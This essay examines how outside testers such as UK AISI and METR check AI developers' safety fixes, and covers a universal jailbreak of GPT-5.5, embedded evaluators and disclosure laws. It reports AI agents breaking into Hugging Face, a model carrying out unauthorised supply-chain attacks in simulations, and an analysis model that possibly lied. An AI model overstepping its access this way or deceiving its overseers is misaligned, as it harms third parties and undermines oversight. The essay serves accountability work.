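OpenAI reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak, which got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several exchanges. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests there were, but since it supplied them, it can hardly object that the institute tested the wrong things.

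OpenAI says this took six hours of expert work. It doesn't mention how much the testers knew about the safeguards, so an ordinary attacker might have needed longer.

In the third sentence, OpenAI writes that it "subsequently made several updates to the safeguard stack". This does not specify which safeguards OpenAI changed or whether it designed the changes to stop this attack. OpenAI discloses in the same sentence that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because of "a configuration issue in the version provided". UK AISI therefore did not confirm the fix, and the updates may have stopped the attack completely, partly or not at all.

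OpenAI doesn't explain the configuration issue or mention offering UK AISI a corrected version before launch. Repeating a finished attack should take much less time than developing it, so a proper retest would probably have taken a few days at most. In the last sentence, the company promises to keep working with the institute on safeguards but doesn't promise a retest.

In the next paragraph, OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked all verified, high-severity hacking jailbreaks from "these campaigns". The phrase refers to campaigns by other outside red-teamers, whom OpenAI doesn't name, so the claim doesn't cover UK AISI's attack. OpenAI also doesn't say how many jailbreaks there were or who ran the final check. OpenAI itself could have tried UK AISI's attack on the launch version, but it doesn't report doing so.

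The figures in the card also don't show whether the updates made the safeguards stronger overall. In difficult cases drawn from real use, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's hacking policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4. In artificial cases, the rates were 97.5% for GPT-5.5 and 97.3% for GPT-5.4. These scores cover only the model's own behaviour, and OpenAI gives no detection rate for the monitor.

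UK AISI published its own account, and two press summaries of it agree with OpenAI on the main points. Digital Watch reports that the jailbreak worked on every request OpenAI provided and that a configuration issue kept the institute from verifying the final version. The Decoder, a technology news site, also gives the six-hour figure, but it says the configuration issue was in the deployed version. If that is right, customers may have had faulty safeguards, whereas OpenAI's wording suggests a problem only in the copy it gave the testers. OpenAI's version seems more likely, since Digital Watch doesn't mention a fault in the released product.

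The institute's account therefore supports what OpenAI said about the fault and the failed check, but it couldn't confirm the repair because the institute had no result to publish. UK AISI later found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, so OpenAI had not stopped such attacks. But no published test shows whether the April attack still worked on GPT-5.5 after the updates.

### What testers may publish

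Some outside tests leave no public trace. METR's confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The restriction covers the model's abilities, the timing of the tests and the developer's name. If such a test led to a fix, outsiders would learn that there had been a problem only if METR or the developer later disclosed it.

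When METR does publish, the company usually has some control over the text. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In the gpt-oss review, a nondisclosure agreement let OpenAI have a passage about an earlier draft removed.

METR's more recent terms vary. The table compares its terms at OpenAI, for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with its terms for two kinds of work at Anthropic.

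| METR's work | What the company could remove | What METR could tell readers about the removals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report doesn't describe |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether the findings depended heavily on it |
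| Embedded work at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Only information in narrow categories set in advance | Whether METR thinks the removals are justified |

METR's statements about what developers removed are useful even though they don't reveal the missing evidence. In August, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. In November, it stated that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take the November conclusions much more on trust.

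A statement about removals won't reveal subtler influence. OpenAI also commented on the August report, and in response METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting researchers in after serious incidents. It writes that these concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing, but that it stands by its conclusions.

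### Grading the documents

Several researchers have tried to measure how completely developers report their tests. One study applied the STREAM criteria to chemical and biological tests and found large gaps in reports from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI counted how many of the biology tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were benchmarks, meaning sets of questions that a computer can grade. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI argues that they are the only tests in use whose results readers can clearly interpret, because readers can usually look at example questions. It found too little information about the other kinds of test to work out what the measured performance meant.

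Google DeepMind's larger share doesn't mean its testing was better, since question sets can miss practical skills. But the finding is bad news for anyone trying to check a repair, because testing a repaired safeguard usually involves people inventing attacks, and those results are much harder to interpret from a short published summary than a score on known questions.

Two groups have proposed standard formats for reporting tests. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, groups the problems with evaluation reports under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability, and proposes a concise standard summary. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that scores the completeness of public test reports. It warns that a high score shows that the documentation is adequate, not that the test was thorough, and that some important facts exist only in internal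 records. Developers might present a high score as proof of good testing, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

OpenAI's passage on UK AISI would probably score fairly well for completeness, because it names the tester and gives the effort, the result and the failed check, but the repair would still be unconfirmed. A score designed for repairs would have to cover how often the attack worked before and after the repair, which versions were tested, and who ran the second test.

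### Separate publication and public retests

Testers who publish their own findings give readers a second account to compare with the developer's. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR's *Updates* page listed ten reviews or tests, each of one company's models, safeguards or safety documents. Seven concerned Anthropic and the other three OpenAI. The page doesn't list everything METR publishes, but it shows the main weakness of this remedy, which is that it works only for companies that give testers access.

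UK AISI also publishes some results itself. On 28 September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had released the model 25 days earlier, so the post came too late to inform the first customers, but it gives the public a baseline. If UK AISI runs the same simulations on the next model, readers won't have to rely on OpenAI's account to see whether the behaviour has become less common.

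METR could do something similar for the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. In March 2026 it announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems. In October it announced that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI. Both efforts uncovered new vulnerabilities. If METR returned and tried the same attacks, and variations on them, it would properly retest whatever the companies had changed.

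Readers can learn a lot from even a small published retest. If an attack that used to work on every request fails on all 30 requests in a repeat test, and those requests are typical, its true success rate is now probably below about 12% (95% confidence interval). Readers need only the number of requests, the number of successes and the version tested to work this out, so the tester could keep the attack itself secret. The tester would still need to try variations of the attack to find out how broad the repair was.

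Something similar already happens with documents. METR published both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research, with an appendix on the differences. It also promised a further review if changes in Anthropic's public revision materially affected METR's opinions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator can see records that never reach a system card. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement, with Accenture, on 18 September 2026. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk directly to employees. To check a fix, an evaluator with this access could read the original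 finding, see what the company changed and compare the company's test results from before and after the change.

Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has many other clients and may not depend on Anthropic's money, but a firm that hopes to build a large business in AI evaluation has some reason not to embarrass an important customer.

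METR doesn't take payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and says the company is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

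Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes terms under which Anthropic cannot veto publication by METR. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic had held a veto over METR's reviews earlier in the year, so these terms give METR considerably more formal independence.

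METR's November study of research speed shows that what an outside evaluator can publish depends on the exact terms of its access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and that they held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, a much broader right than the one it announced in October, possibly because the work began two months before that announcement.

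The published study includes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and a benchmark analysis that gives 1.9 times. But other ways of doing that analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The redacted evidence would presumably help readers judge why METR chose a figure near 2. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it might therefore not have settled the argument, but outsiders could have taken part in it.

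METR read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which contained details that no outsider could have found without such access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its wording with that of the public version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not to twice the earlier pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

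Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it obscured how close and how uncertain the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An embedded evaluator could compare a company's public and private accounts of a fix in the same way, and tell readers if the company's claim was stronger than its evidence. METR's two November reports are about the pace of research, so they don't show how well this would work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

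### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders access to internal records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at the company and published their findings on 26 August. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another.

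The most useful lesson for checking repairs is how METR tested whether its records were complete. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection in its draft report, OpenAI invited the team back and used a simpler, broader search to provide 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had already supplied.

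METR then tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages, each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, although many transcripts had small gaps. The additional visits led METR to significantly expand and revise its report. An auditor could check a company's repairs similarly, by choosing reported flaws at random and tracing each one to a specific change and a test of the result.

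METR did not check OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check the claims in it. The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has prevented them from doing it again.

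METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and could only request data. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents in the incident, so METR couldn't run it. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them, though most of the remaining agents ran on that same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

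OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as paraphrases, so readers can tell which wording is METR's.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks that in a fuller investigation, outsiders should look for the causes of the misbehaviour in training and assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address them. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

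### Disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted information for five years.

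SB 53 requires developers to disclose information about outside evaluators but doesn't require a retest, so it would not have closed the gap in OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5. It makes specific claims more credible, because a company that falsely reported blocking a dangerous jailbreak could face a penalty. It has less effect on vague claims such as "several updates", and may encourage them, because they are harder to prove false.

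The European Union's AI Act relies more on regulators than on the public. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and give documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice give the office a detailed report on each model. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

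The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the closest either law comes to a compulsory retest. However, the regulators must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so they might confirm that a fix had failed without the public seeing the evidence.

Amodei wants American legislation to require more. His five proposed principles include testing and auditing, as well as embedded evaluators. Such a law could give evaluators access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but it would need to specify what they may publish.

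### Which checks are compatible with secrecy?

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A full description of a jailbreak and its repair would help attackers look for variations, particularly if the repair is narrow. Sharing more information with testers also means it could be stolen from more places. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

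Companies also want to protect commercial information. Anthropic gives computing and training details as examples of what it can't share publicly. It told METR that its November redactions were meant to keep other developers from speeding up, which is a commercial reason and, if faster progress is dangerous, also a safety reason. This is a strong argument for hiding training methods but a much weaker one for hiding retest results, because a competitor would learn very little about building a model from the number of times a jailbreak worked.

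A third argument is that a company that expects every embarrassing detail to become public may show testers less, and they may then find fewer faults. METR's footnote about its work at OpenAI shows that testers take this concern seriously. The argument is strongest during testing. Once a company has publicly announced a repair, it has less reason to object if the tester reports whether it worked.

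Several checks would respect most of these concerns.

| Check | What the public learns | What can stay secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retest by the original tester | How often the old attack works on a named version | The attack and the requests |
| Tester's own statement | Whether it confirmed the repair and, if not, why | How it tested |
| Statement about redactions | Whether important evidence is missing | The evidence |
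| Delayed publication | The details, once they no longer help attackers | The details until then |
| Audit by an embedded evaluator or regulator | Whether internal records support the company's claim | The records |

A statement from the tester would take the least work, since it could be a single sentence. An audit would reveal more, but it takes much more work and requires trusting the auditor. Delayed publication suits ordinary software flaws, which a company can fix completely. It works less well for jailbreaks, because an old technique may help someone attack a newer model.

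These checks would be fairer if every developer had to use them. OpenAI chose to disclose that UK AISI could not verify its fix, and The Decoder cited this as further proof that jailbreaks remain a serious weakness. OpenAI might have avoided some of that criticism by mentioning only its updates. If developers had to state in their system cards whether the outside tester had confirmed the fix for each serious problem it found, they could no longer look safer by leaving out a failed check.
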